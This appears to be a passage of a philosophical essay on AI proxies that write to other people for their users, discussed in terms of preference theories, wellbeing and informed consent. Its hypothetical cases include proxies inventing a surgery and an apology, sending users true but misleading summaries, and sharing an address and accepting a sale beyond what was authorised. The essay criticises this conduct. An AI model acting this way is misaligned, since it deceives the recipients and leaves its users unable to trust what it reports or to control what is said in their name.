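Some objections to lying are about outcomes. Ruth may dislike the lie only because the landlord could find out and refuse to renew her lease. Heathwood gives a simpler example of wanting one thing for the sake of another. He wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, so turning it on does him no good if no music comes out. If the landlord never finds out, the lie may deprive Ruth of nothing she wanted for its own sake. One could test whether she has a process preference by asking if she would still object if she were certain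 that nobody would ever know.

Ruth may never have thought about any of this before using the proxy, but a person can have preferences she hasn't considered. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), includes unconscious wants among a person's interests and explains wanting partly in terms of how something would ordinarily affect her attitudes. Ruth can be against a false story about heart surgery without ever having imagined it. She may have no preference on other points, such as whether the proxy begins with "Hi" or "Hello", and then there is nothing to satisfy or frustrate.

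### What she would want if she had read the record

People sometimes want something only because they don't know enough about it. Someone may want to drink from a river without knowing that the water will make her sick. Informed-preference theories deal with such cases by appealing to what a person would want if she had the relevant information. Their supporters mostly use them to explain what is good for people, but a provider might also claim that its proxies satisfy the preferences users would have if they knew more.

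The philosopher Richard Brandt counted desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) discusses this kind of theory as the one most defenders of the desire approach had come to accept. The economist John Harsanyi similarly counted what people would prefer if they had the facts and reasoned carefully, and *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) lists him among the supporters of this kind of theory.

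In Railton's version, we imagine that a person, A, gains complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation and reasons without error. We then ask what this improved person, A+, would want A to want if she were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

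Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than for herself, because the two have different needs. A+ already knows everything, so she needs no more information, but she may still want A to seek it. A Ruth-Plus who had read the record wouldn't need to read it again, but she might well want Ruth to read it before the landlord asks how she is feeling.

These theories have trouble explaining why anyone should correct a person's desires. According to Sobel, David Enoch compares correcting them to improving a watch. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no reason to improve the watch. So Enoch asks why, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, we shouldn't use the desires she already has. Sobel replies that information lets her respond to what an option is really like. People at a careful ice cream tasting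 clean their palates between flavors for the same reason. On this view, Ruth's reaction to the actual message matters more than her reaction to what she imagines the proxy wrote.

Sobel had earlier been one of the main critics of these theories, arguing in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that basing a person's wellbeing on her fully informed preferences is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum discussion, reconstructs the argument. To compare two possible lives, the informed person must know what each is like. She would have to live both, because some experiences may teach her things she can't learn any other way. If she remembers the first life while living the second, she may not experience the second as someone without those memories would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the same lives differently at different times.

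*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) raises two further objections, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. Rosati doubts that a person must care what her informed self wants. The informed self might need emotional capacities that the person lacks in order to understand all her options, and someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an empathetic version of herself. Rosati also doubts that the informed self is a coherent idea. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness might lack the settled character needed to prefer either one.

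Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that such a person is impossible. He also notes that her objections apply to full information, and suggests that she might accept a theory based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Under that theory, if the provider deleted the record and nobody else could tell Ruth about the lie, her informed preferences might no longer oppose it, because she would no longer be capable of knowing about it. But deleting a message shouldn't make it more acceptable to her. The test should be what she would want if she knew what the proxy had said, whether or not anyone can still tell her.

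That question is much easier than the ones Sobel and Rosati raise. Ruth only has to imagine reading a few emails, not living another life or acquiring a new personality. Railton notes that we generally think there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if her beliefs changed in limited ways. For example, Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving for milk if he learned what it would do to him. Similarly, if Ruth cared about honesty, learning about the lie would make her wish the proxy hadn't told it.

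Even so, the answer can depend on when we imagine her reading the record. If she had read the message before the proxy sent it, she would have stopped it. If she reads it in December, she may prefer to say nothing, because she could lose the apartment if she confessed. She can prefer that without approving of what the proxy said.

The order in which she reads things may matter too. She may feel more ashamed if she sees the landlord's kind reply before the lie that prompted it than if she first reads a paragraph about her savings. Railton suggests that we could work out what a fully informed person wants by adding facts one at a time. This assumes that the order doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also warns that giving someone information to discover her interests may change the psychology we are trying to measure. A user who never cared about tone might come to care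 after reading forty pages of cheerful messages sent in her name.

Sometimes a preference depends on which option comes about. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a person who would prefer to be unmarried if she married and married if she stayed single. Ruth might be ashamed of the lower rent if she got it through a lie, but resent the higher rent if the proxy had been honest. There may be no single answer to what she would have wanted. A commenter in *Against utilitarianism* argues that such gaps are harmless, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to settle every case. That seems right, as long as nobody uses the unclear cases to excuse the clear ones. If Ruth opposes lying about her health however the question is put, the proxy acted against her informed preference.

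Even when informed preferences are definite, they shouldn't simply replace the user's actual ones. Heathwood objects that getting something you don't want isn't necessarily good for you just because your informed self would want it. If a proxy ignored Ruth's instructions on the assumption that she would agree if she knew more, it would be relying on a claim that is especially hard for her to check.

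### When a misleading summary shapes what she wants

Suppose Ruth's summary had read, "I made a personal appeal to your landlord, and he was very understanding. Your rent will be $1,650 from November 1." Every statement in it is true. Pleased with the result, she tells the proxy to do the same next year. The proxy invents a second operation, and the landlord agrees to keep the rent the same.

Whether that satisfies her preference depends on what she meant by "the same". If she wanted the proxy to repeat whatever it had done, the second lie satisfies it. But she understood the summary to describe an honest appeal, so she probably wanted another one. In that case, the second lie frustrates the preference she expressed, although the proxy could cite her instruction as evidence that she had asked for it.

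The difficulty arises because Ruth can want a message under one description and oppose the same message under another. Forrester gives the example of Lois Lane, who wants to kiss Superman and wants not to kiss Clark Kent. She kisses Superman and is happy until she learns that he is Clark Kent. Ruth likewise wanted the proxy to make a personal appeal and didn't want it to lie, and she knows the message only as a personal appeal.

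Now suppose she really did want the proxy to do exactly what it had done, whatever that was, because she trusted it. This is a genuine preference, even though it rests on a mistake. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a theory that counts people's actual desires, including ill-informed ones. In his example, a thirsty person drinks from a river without knowing it is polluted. On his view, drinking is good for her in that it satisfies her thirst, but bad for her overall because it makes her sick and frustrates many other desires.

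Ruth's instruction can go wrong in the same way. If the proxy follows it, it satisfies her preference for repeating last year's approach but frustrates her stronger preference for honesty. She wanted to repeat the approach only because she thought it was an acceptable way to keep her rent down. The provider could truthfully say that its proxy had done what she wanted, but this would be a poor defense. Examples like this help explain why the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them only when they are well informed.

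### Does no inspection mean no preference satisfaction?

Someone might still argue that a conversation can't satisfy a user's preferences if she never inspects the record. Applied to Ruth, the argument would run as follows:

1. Ruth has not inspected the record.
2. If she has not inspected it, she doesn't know what the proxy said.
3. If she doesn't know what it said, she doesn't know whether the conversation satisfied her preferences.
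4. A preference is satisfied only if the person who has it knows that it is.
5. Therefore, the conversation did not satisfy her preferences.

The second premise isn't always true, because Ruth could find out in other ways. For example, the landlord might send flowers and wish her a quick recovery. The third premise is false for outcome preferences, since she can learn what her rent is without knowing how the proxy negotiated it. But a defender could limit the argument to process preferences and to users who have no other source of information. The first three premises would then be true, and the argument would depend on the fourth.

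The fourth premise is false. If it were true, the confidant in Forrester's example wouldn't have satisfied the author's desire for publication until the author heard about it, even though people were already reading the book. The rule is even stranger when applied to frustrated preferences. Matt Robb didn't want Muse to send strangers his address, but by this rule Muse didn't frustrate that preference until it told him late that night, after Usman had come and gone.

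The premise would also defeat the purpose of inspection. Enoch's watch example illustrates that checking makes sense when the answer doesn't depend on the check. A user reads the record to find out whether the proxy did what she wanted. If the proxy couldn't have done what she wanted until she knew about it, her reading would help create the fact she was trying to discover.

Some preferences require the user to know something, because knowing is part of what she wants. Robb expected Muse to check with him before agreeing to a sale, which Muse couldn't have done without telling him about the offer. A user who wants to understand everything said in her name also won't get what she wants if she can't see it. But a user who tells her proxy, "Turn him down kindly, and don't show me what you wrote," can get what she wants from a kind message she never reads.

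Without the fourth premise, the argument shows only that Ruth doesn't know whether the conversation satisfied her process preferences, so she has no good grounds for saying either way.

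## Whether words the user never sees can improve wellbeing

A proxy can do exactly what its user wanted without making her life any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers count only what is ultimately good for a person as part of her wellbeing. That excludes things that are good only as a means to something else, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example.

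A message the user never sees can benefit her through its effects. If a proxy's letter gets Ana a job she loves, the job improves her life even if she never reads the letter. Theories of wellbeing disagree about whether the letter's content also affects her wellbeing in itself, apart from its consequences.

### Two sisters who speak again

Miriam and Tess haven't spoken for six years. Miriam nursed their mother through her last illness, while Tess, who lived abroad, hardly visited. Both sisters now have proxies that handle family messages. Miriam has told hers that she will talk to Tess again if Tess apologizes. Tess has told hers that she misses Miriam, but she thinks she did nothing wrong.

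Tess's proxy writes that Tess is ashamed of leaving Miriam to cope alone. Miriam's proxy accepts the apology, and each sister gets the same summary: "She would like to talk again." Tess calls that weekend, and soon they talk every Sunday. Neither mentions the illness, and Miriam assumes that Tess apologized.

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. According to hedonism, wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham's version measures each experience by its duration and intensity. Suppose Miriam enjoys each hour-long call at an intensity of 3. Over two years, she gets 300 units of pleasure from about 100 calls. If she then learned that the proxy had invented the apology, and spent 200 hours in distress at an intensity of 4, she would lose 800 units and end up at −500.

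For a hedonist, the invented apology is bad for Miriam only if it has effects like these. If she never finds out, and wouldn't have been happier without the calls, the proxies improved her life. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better than others by nature, and talking to a sister might well be one of the better ones. But the calls feel the same to Miriam whether or not Tess is sorry, so it is hard to see how a hedonist could count them as worse because Tess isn't.

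On a desire theory, the sisters' wellbeing depends on which of their desires came true, whether or not they know about it. Both wanted to be in touch again, and they are. But Miriam also wanted an apology from Tess and didn't get one, while Tess didn't want to take the blame and her proxy took it for her. If Miriam wanted her sister back much more than the apology, she is probably better off on this theory. If she wanted contact only with a sister who was sorry, she didn't get what she wanted, however much she enjoys the calls. Over time, though, she may come to want the Sunday calls for their own sake, and each new call would then satisfy that desire.

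Happier Lives Institute describes the objection that desire theories get the explanation backwards. Miriam wants her sister back because a close relationship is good, and it would be odd to say the relationship is good only because she wants it. Objective-list theories avoid this by holding that some things make a person's life better whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The usual lists include friendship, knowledge, success, virtue and health.

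On such a theory, the sisters have regained their relationship but don't fully know how. The list alone isn't enough to compare that gain with the missing knowledge. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks a theory of wellbeing would have to explain how to make such comparisons, and he doubts that anyone will produce one that does. Few people would give up a sister for an accurate account of how they made up, but the comparison is harder here because the missing knowledge also concerns the relationship itself. Miriam wrongly believes that Tess regrets leaving her alone with their mother.

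### The deceived businessman

In *Me and My Life* (1994), Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy, still believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbors were only pretending to care about him, and his partner was stealing from the company.

Another man has all the same experiences, but his family really does love him. Hedonism implies that the two men's lives went equally well for them. Most people think the deceived man's life went worse, which suggests that wellbeing depends on more than how life feels.

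A hedonist can reply that we are judging more than his wellbeing. We may be imagining how he would feel if he found out, or condemning his wife and partner for how they treated him. Kagan suggests a different reply, that a man can be well off even though his life isn't going well. What his wife secretly thinks of him is a fact about his life, but doesn't change anything in his mind or body. If Kagan is right, the invented apology could be a flaw in Miriam's life without making Miriam herself worse off.

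Like the businessman, Miriam has her beliefs about someone she loves controlled by others. But his family faked their affection, and Tess really did miss Miriam. The sisters' case would be much closer to his if the proxies had never handed the conversation over to them. If Miriam and Tess never called, and each instead received a cheerful weekly summary of what their proxies had written to each other, each might feel close to a sister who had not thought about her in months.

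### The experience machine

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974 and revised it in 1989. The machine can give you any experiences you like, including those of "loving someone and being loved in return". After you connect, you will not remember choosing to. Nozick asks whether you would connect for the rest of your life.

Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two studies in which 84% and 71% of participants refused to plug into the experience machine, although hedonism seems to imply that they should accept. Opponents of hedonism argue that the best explanation for this refusal is that contact with reality is good for people in itself. Hawkins (2016) notes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers think the case refutes every theory of wellbeing based only on mental states, but she considers its implications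 more complicated.

People may also refuse Nozick's machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, supports this explanation by reversing the case. Participants imagine learning that they have been living in a simulation and can unplug. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most participants should want to unplug. But in De Brigard's original experiments, about half chose to stay, even when the life outside was that of a rich artist in Monaco.

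Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. A slight majority chose the machine for him, compared with 16% who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version. Weijers also found about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine had ignored the terms of the case, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

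These results make the refusals weaker evidence against hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true. People might also have sensible reasons for preferring the life they know. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that De Brigard's participants wanted to keep their existing relationships. The people in those relationships might not exist outside the machine. If Smith is right, some people care more about familiar relationships than about whether those relationships are real.

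A hidden proxy conversation is like the machine in that a provider can make a user feel that her relationships are going well by changing what she reads about them, without changing the relationships. Such a feeling can depend heavily on belief. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) report two randomized studies with 492 participants. People felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after emotionally engaging text conversations, but only when the researchers had labeled the AI as human.

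The comparison with the machine no longer holds once the sisters start talking, because Tess and Miriam can surprise each other, disagree, or visit each other in the hospital. Contact with a real person may also have benefits that a pleasant conversation with software doesn't. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes an experiment in which students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became less lonely. Students who texted an empathetic chatbot ended up as lonely as those who only wrote one-sentence journal entries.

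However, the apology is still not real after the calls begin. Nozick's machine replaces a person's whole life, whereas the proxies gave Miriam one false belief and real contact with her sister.

### How much a user must know to be authentically happy

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) argues that wellbeing is authentic happiness. On this view, people are happy when they are satisfied with their lives, both in how their lives feel and in how they judge them. Their happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous, meaning that they know what matters about their situation and judge their lives by standards that are really their own. The theory therefore gives weight to how people feel about their lives without implying that the deceived businessman's life goes well.

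Sumner does not require all of a person's beliefs about her life to be true, because people differ in how much their illusions matter to them. He imagines a woman who has been happy for years with a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were a waste or still be glad of them, and Sumner thinks that is up to her. Information is relevant to her wellbeing if having it would change how satisfied she is with her life, given what she cares about.

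By this test, Miriam doesn't need to know most of what the proxies wrote. But if learning that Tess never apologized would spoil her happiness at having her sister back, she is not informed until she knows it. She could read 39 of 40 messages and still miss the only one that mattered. Someone who wanted her sister back with or without an apology might not need to read any of them.

The test can also give different answers at different times. In the first week, learning about the invented apology might have made Miriam hang up on Tess. After five years of Sunday calls, she might laugh. By then, nothing in the record would change how she feels, so her happiness could arguably count as informed even though she knows no more about what was said than she did at the start.

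Even if Miriam's happiness is authentic, she can't tell that from how happy she feels, because she would feel the same if the record contained something that would ruin her happiness. Sumner generally accepts what people say about how their lives are going unless there is reason to think they are uninformed or not judging for themselves. There seems to be such a reason when someone's happiness depends on a conversation she has never seen.

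A proxy could also make Miriam's happiness less autonomous. Suppose it had spent months telling her that apologies rarely help, until she stopped wanting one. She might then be satisfied with the reconciliation only because the proxy had lowered her standards. Reading the record would show her how this happened, but it might not restore her old standards.

### What people may need to say for themselves

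Some benefits of a conversation, such as being known, may depend on the user doing the talking. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who ask AI for advice about their messages. One of them, Phoebe, said she wanted people to get to know her "through my own expressions, not through AI". Part of being known is deciding what to reveal and seeing how the other person takes it. Tess does neither if she doesn't know what her proxy told Miriam, even if it accurately described many things about her, such as where she works and what she is reading.

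*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) argues that people normally feel understood by each other because they take time to explain and listen, and risk opening up. In one of its studies, people who used a flattering AI for three weeks became less satisfied with their real social interactions. That AI gave people advice and didn't speak for them, so the study doesn't show what proxies would do. But a proxy that always wrote with perfect patience might similarly make the person it speaks for seem tiring to talk to directly.

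An apology may also need to come from the person herself. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) explains that apologies can ease resentment and make forgiveness possible, and that their effects depend on empathy, sincerity and whether people see the apologizer as a moral agent. Miriam's resentment eased because she believed Tess had apologized. But Tess still doesn't accept that she did something wrong, and Miriam may discover this the next time they discuss their mother.

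In the hypothetical scenarios of *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants thought that apologies and thanks labeled as AI-assisted revealed less about whether the sender was warm. The label also weakened bad impressions, since people who boasted or blamed someone seemed less cold if AI had helped write the message.

Writing can also benefit the writer, however the reader responds. While trying to explain why she stayed abroad, Tess might have discovered that she did regret it. Many people seem reluctant to give up that kind of benefit. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 Americans, found that people who worried about losing personal fulfillment were less keen to have AI take over a task. This doesn't show whether they would actually lose it.

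Finally, people get better at difficult conversations by having them. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* reports that many users of dating apps complain about matches who were engaging in text but boring in person. Tess and Miriam may have a similar problem if their first argument is also the first difficult conversation they have had in six years. But without the proxies, they might not have had any conversations.

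### When the alternative is silence

A proxy may not take away someone's chance to practice or express herself if she would otherwise say nothing. She might be too anxious to call, have a disability that makes writing exhausting, or not speak the recipient's language well enough.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps people in these situations. *From Content to Strategy* reports that some participants who had trouble picking up on hints found AI guidance useful, although about half of those interviewed saw little effect. Another participant, Kelly, discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her, and said she "almost wanted to cry" because her mother was trying so hard. That effort might have been less obvious if a proxy had sent the messages without her mother's involvement.

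In a 2024 study by Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 11 autistic adults asked for advice about social difficulties at work. They strongly preferred a chatbot's answers to those of a person disguised as a chatbot. However, a coach who helps autistic people find jobs thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. Valencia and colleagues (2023) had 12 users of speech-generating devices test AI-written phrases. The users thought the phrases could save them time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. Both studies were small, and their participants could see what the AI wrote.

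Recipients may also be more forgiving when AI helps only with language. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher, in which people found apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive when the sender had used AI to write them. The effect was weaker when the sender decided what to apologize for and used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar.

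This distinction is harder to apply to a user who can't read the language her proxy writes in. If Tess needed to write to a Polish landlord and knew no Polish, she would have to trust the proxy even if it showed her every word. She might still be much better off than if she couldn't write to him at all.

The people most interested in proxies may also have the most to gain from them. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* found that the dating-app users most open to conversational agents were those who were frustrated with their matches or whose matches rarely led to conversations. But users in the survey reacted only to pictures of a proposed feature, so the results don't show whether the agents would help them.

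### Measured effects on mood, trust and closeness

In most of the experiments, AI suggests words or writes a message for someone to send. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found that suggested replies made conversations more positive, but that people thought worse of partners they suspected of using them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* describes another early experiment, in which AI rephrased messages in political discussions to make them more polite and validating. Partners rated the conversations more highly, although their views on policy did not consistently change.

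Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, randomly assigned 401 people to write either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on gratitude. An AI either suggested wording as they wrote or asked them questions to help them think. Suggested wording improved the writers' balance of positive over negative feelings by 0.8 to 1.6 points on a scale from −24 to 24, while questions did not improve it.

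That is a small difference, and the study had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show that either kind of help was better than none. Among people who received suggestions, those who accepted more of them felt the text was less their own. A user whose proxy writes the entire letter may get none of the benefit of thinking about what she is grateful for.

The evidence on trust is mixed. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* had 1,637 participants play a game in which they could trust another player with money, sometimes after that player had sent them a message written with AI help. The help made little or no difference to trust, even when participants knew about it. By contrast, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analyzed 990 evaluations of writing and found that disclosing AI authorship generally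 made the author seem less trustworthy and less caring, especially in personal messages.

These findings are compatible because deciding whether to risk money on a stranger is different from judging whether a friend cares about you. Miriam would probably react more like the readers of personal messages.

People who don't know that AI wrote a message usually give the sender full credit for it. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 participants emails in four imaginary situations. Participants thought much worse of senders they knew had generated the whole email with AI. When the researchers didn't mention AI, participants judged the senders almost exactly as they judged people who had written the emails themselves, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

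In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes a follow-up with more than 1,300 people that included an AI-generated apology and again found that people penalized senders when they knew about the AI. Molnar told PsyPost, in *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, that handing such personal communication to AI "may even feel like a betrayal". A relationship can therefore benefit from AI-written messages for as long as the recipient doesn't find out.

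The same pattern appears when people seek comfort. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites two reviews in which people rated AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones in all 19 comparisons. But people rate the same reply as less empathic when they learn that AI wrote it.

Few studies let AI join conversations without someone approving its messages. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) secretly placed autonomous agents in small groups with 786 people, who couldn't reliably tell which teammates were human. They trusted the AI teammates slightly less than the human ones, at 5.22 out of 7 compared with 5.47. The gap was larger between supportive agents, which averaged 5.57, and contrarian ones, which averaged 4.87. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty,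 You and Banerjee (2026) studied online discussions among 221 students. The share of students who received no reply was 63% without AI and 27% or 21% with AI agents, depending on the type of agent. In both studies, however, the agents didn't speak on anyone else's behalf.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) included full delegation. In one version of its bargaining game, an AI could make and answer offers that the player couldn't veto. But players were trading chips, so we can learn little from it about how sisters would get along. *Social Media Clones* (2025) is closer in subject because it examines AI versions of people that maintain their relationships, but its participants responded to imagined designs. Volar, a dating app on which users' AI versions flirted with each other before the users met, shut down in 2024. According to Scientific American, no studies show whether people who use AI to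 chat on dating apps get more dates.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) provides the closest evidence on what happens to feelings as they pass between AI systems. It tested chains of up to 100 AI agents, each of which rewrote the text it received. People rated how genuine a highly emotional post felt at 6.02 out of 7 before this process and 4.74 after it, and their feeling of connection fell from 4.01 to 3.38. They also became less willing to support the person who wrote it. Two sisters' proxies would form a much shorter chain, so they might lose much less, but they could also add feelings that were never there, as Tess's proxy did.

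## What users and recipients consent to

Tess never approved the apology her proxy sent to Miriam, but she had switched the proxy on. If she complained, the provider could reply that she had agreed to let the proxy write to her family. Miriam had agreed to much less. She used a proxy of her own for family messages, but nobody had asked whether she would accept an apology written by software.

Consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. It doesn't show that the act gives her what she wants, since people consent to operations they later regret. So even perfect consent from Tess wouldn't show that the apology satisfied her preferences. But if her consent was defective, the provider can't argue that she chose what she got.

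### Agreeing to words that don't exist yet

The most developed account of consent comes from medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements that most writers accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They think the list is a poor definition because it reflects the concerns of doctors and courts. By their definition, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others.

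Disclosure is harder for a proxy than for surgery, where the surgeon can describe the operation beforehand. When Ana switches on a proxy to sell her bicycle, nobody can show her its messages, because it will write them in reply to buyers who haven't contacted her yet. The provider can still tell her what kinds of messages to expect, what personal information the proxy can use, and how often it exceeded its instructions in tests.

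Faden and Beauchamp also deny that consent always requires disclosure. A doctor who needs an operation may already know enough about it to give informed consent without an explanation. An engineer who has tested a proxy for a year might not need one either. Most users lack that experience, so they depend on what the provider tells them.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything that the other party ought to disclose. Ana could skip a paragraph about data storage and still validly consent to having the proxy answer buyers. But *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires people to understand what they are authorizing. At a minimum, Ana needs to know that the proxy will write as her without showing her the messages, and that it can commit her to a sale. Matt Robb seems to have missed the last point when he chose "Allow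 Always" for Muse.

Ana's choice is voluntary if she could easily sell the bicycle without a proxy. An employee's choice is less clearly voluntary if her manager expects her to answer clients through one. An app can also pressure users by interrupting them at every message until they grant permanent permission. This probably doesn't amount to controlling them, but it makes the permission weaker evidence of what they want.

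To authorize someone, a person must knowingly give them the right to act and accept some responsibility for what they do. In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, John accepts a treatment plan only because his doctor has ordered it, so he submits to the plan without authorizing it. *Informed Consent*, an Encyclopedia.com article, also treats deciding in favor of a plan and authorizing it as separate elements.

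A user can say "yes" to an AI proxy without meaning to approve a message. The Korea Herald reports that Google's Gemini texted a colleague of a user at dawn while the user was discussing an imaginary smuggling scenario with it. The user said this happened without consent. Google said the user might have answered "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send the message. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person who types "yes" in the middle of a story may only mean to continue the story.

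Faden and Beauchamp distinguish real authorization from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. They cite a North Carolina law under which a signed form could count as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient hadn't. They also imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are twenty-one, who decides after careful thought to give her twin sister a kidney. Carol authorizes the operation, but her consent has no legal effect.

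A log showing that Robb pressed "Allow Always" is evidence that he gave the rule-satisfying kind of consent, but it doesn't establish that he authorized Muse to close a sale. Faden and Beauchamp think consent rules are better, other things being equal, when they produce more real authorizations and accept fewer counterfeit ones. By that standard, Muse would have done better to ask separately for permission to answer questions, share an address and accept an offer.

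People can still consent to messages that haven't been written yet. Faden and Beauchamp say that people can authorize broadly, by giving general guidelines, or narrowly, by approving one specific procedure. They even accept that a patient could authorize her physician to make every decision about her treatment. Ana could give her proxy similar freedom if she understood that she was doing so, though it might not be wise.

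### Biobanks, waivers and interpreters

People already accept many acts they can't foresee or follow. A biobank stores tissue and health information for future research, and its donors usually give broad consent, which covers many unspecified studies within certain limits. *The consent problem within DNA biobanks* explains that biobanks can't describe in detail the health information they will collect later, because nobody knows which diseases donors will develop. Donors learn only what sorts of research to expect and who will do it. Biobanks usually argue that this is enough if donors can withdraw, since asking them again for every study would be too expensive.

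The philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason objects that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. In *Conditions for Informed Broad Consent*, Marantz answers with Gert Helgesson's argument that some people would make the same decision whatever else they learned, so telling them more wouldn't make their consent better informed in the way that matters.

This reply works for some of what a proxy writes. Ana may not care how it describes the bicycle's color, so she needs no warning about that, but she would care if it denied that the bicycle had been in a crash. The denial is a material fact, meaning one that could change whether she accepts what the proxy did in her name. Helgesson's argument doesn't justify keeping such facts from her, and a provider can't assume it knows in advance which facts are material to each user.

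Biobank donors also have protections that Ana lacks. An ethics committee typically reviews a study before researchers use the samples, whereas nobody reviews each message from a proxy. Donors can also usually withdraw their samples from new studies, but Ana can't take back an offer that a buyer has already accepted.

A patient can waive information by asking her doctor to go ahead without telling her the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses such waivers among the exceptions to the usual requirement of informed consent. It also quotes ancient advice to physicians to "conceal most things from the patient", but in that case the doctor decides what the patient won't know.

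P10, who chose not to read her AI companion's letters, resembles the patient who waives information, while a user whose provider withholds the record is more like the patient of the ancient physician. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that patients should be able to get more information when they want it and to withdraw their consent. A patient who declines details can ask for them later because her doctor still has them, but a user who declines to read a record can't read it later if the provider has deleted it.

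A patient can also waive only her own right to know. P10 can decide not to read the letters, but she can't waive any rights for the people who receive them.

Interpreters are the closest comparison, because a patient who depends on one can't check what the interpreter says for her. *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores et al., 2003) reports 396 errors in 13 recorded visits to a children's clinic where someone interpreted between Spanish and English, or about 31 per visit. Roughly half were omissions, and 63% of all errors could have affected the child's care. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, in her child's ears.

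Training makes a large difference to how serious interpreters' errors are. In a 2012 study of 57 emergency visits, Flores and colleagues found that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% for untrained people who stepped in and 20% when there was no interpreter. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%.

A patient can reasonably accept a good interpreter despite these errors, because without one she may be unable to talk to her doctor at all. She also knows what she wanted to say, and everyone in the room knows someone is interpreting. If the doctor gives an odd reply, she can ask what happened. Ana's proxy, by contrast, can tell someone who doesn't know it exists something she never meant to say, when she isn't there to notice the reply.

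The researchers could count the errors, which the patients couldn't have done themselves, because they had recordings and people who understood both languages. Users of proxies could benefit from similar research without reading their own records, as long as somebody reads a fair sample. Ana could learn from an average error rate how much risk she was accepting, but not whether her own proxy had made a mistake.

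These comparisons suggest that broad consent can be relied on only if the acts have limits, somebody knows the risks, the person who consented can stop, and someone answers for mistakes.

| Condition | Biobank donor | Patient who waives information | Patient with an interpreter | User of an AI proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Certain kinds of research | Her own treatment | What she and the doctor say | Her instructions and settings, which may be vague |
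| Known risks | Researchers and reviewers can assess them | Her doctor knows them | Studies have measured error rates | Depends on tests and on whether anyone reads records |
| A way to stop | Withdraw from future studies | Ask for the information after all | Ask for another interpreter | Switch it off, though earlier messages remain sent |
| Someone accountable | The biobank and its researchers | The doctor | The interpreter and the hospital | Often unclear between user and provider |

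Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, draws similar conditions from how organizations delegate work. Users should decide what an agent may do, limit its scope, and be able to revoke its authority and contest its actions. Mateescu warns against inferring the agent's authority from default settings or acceptance of a platform's general terms.

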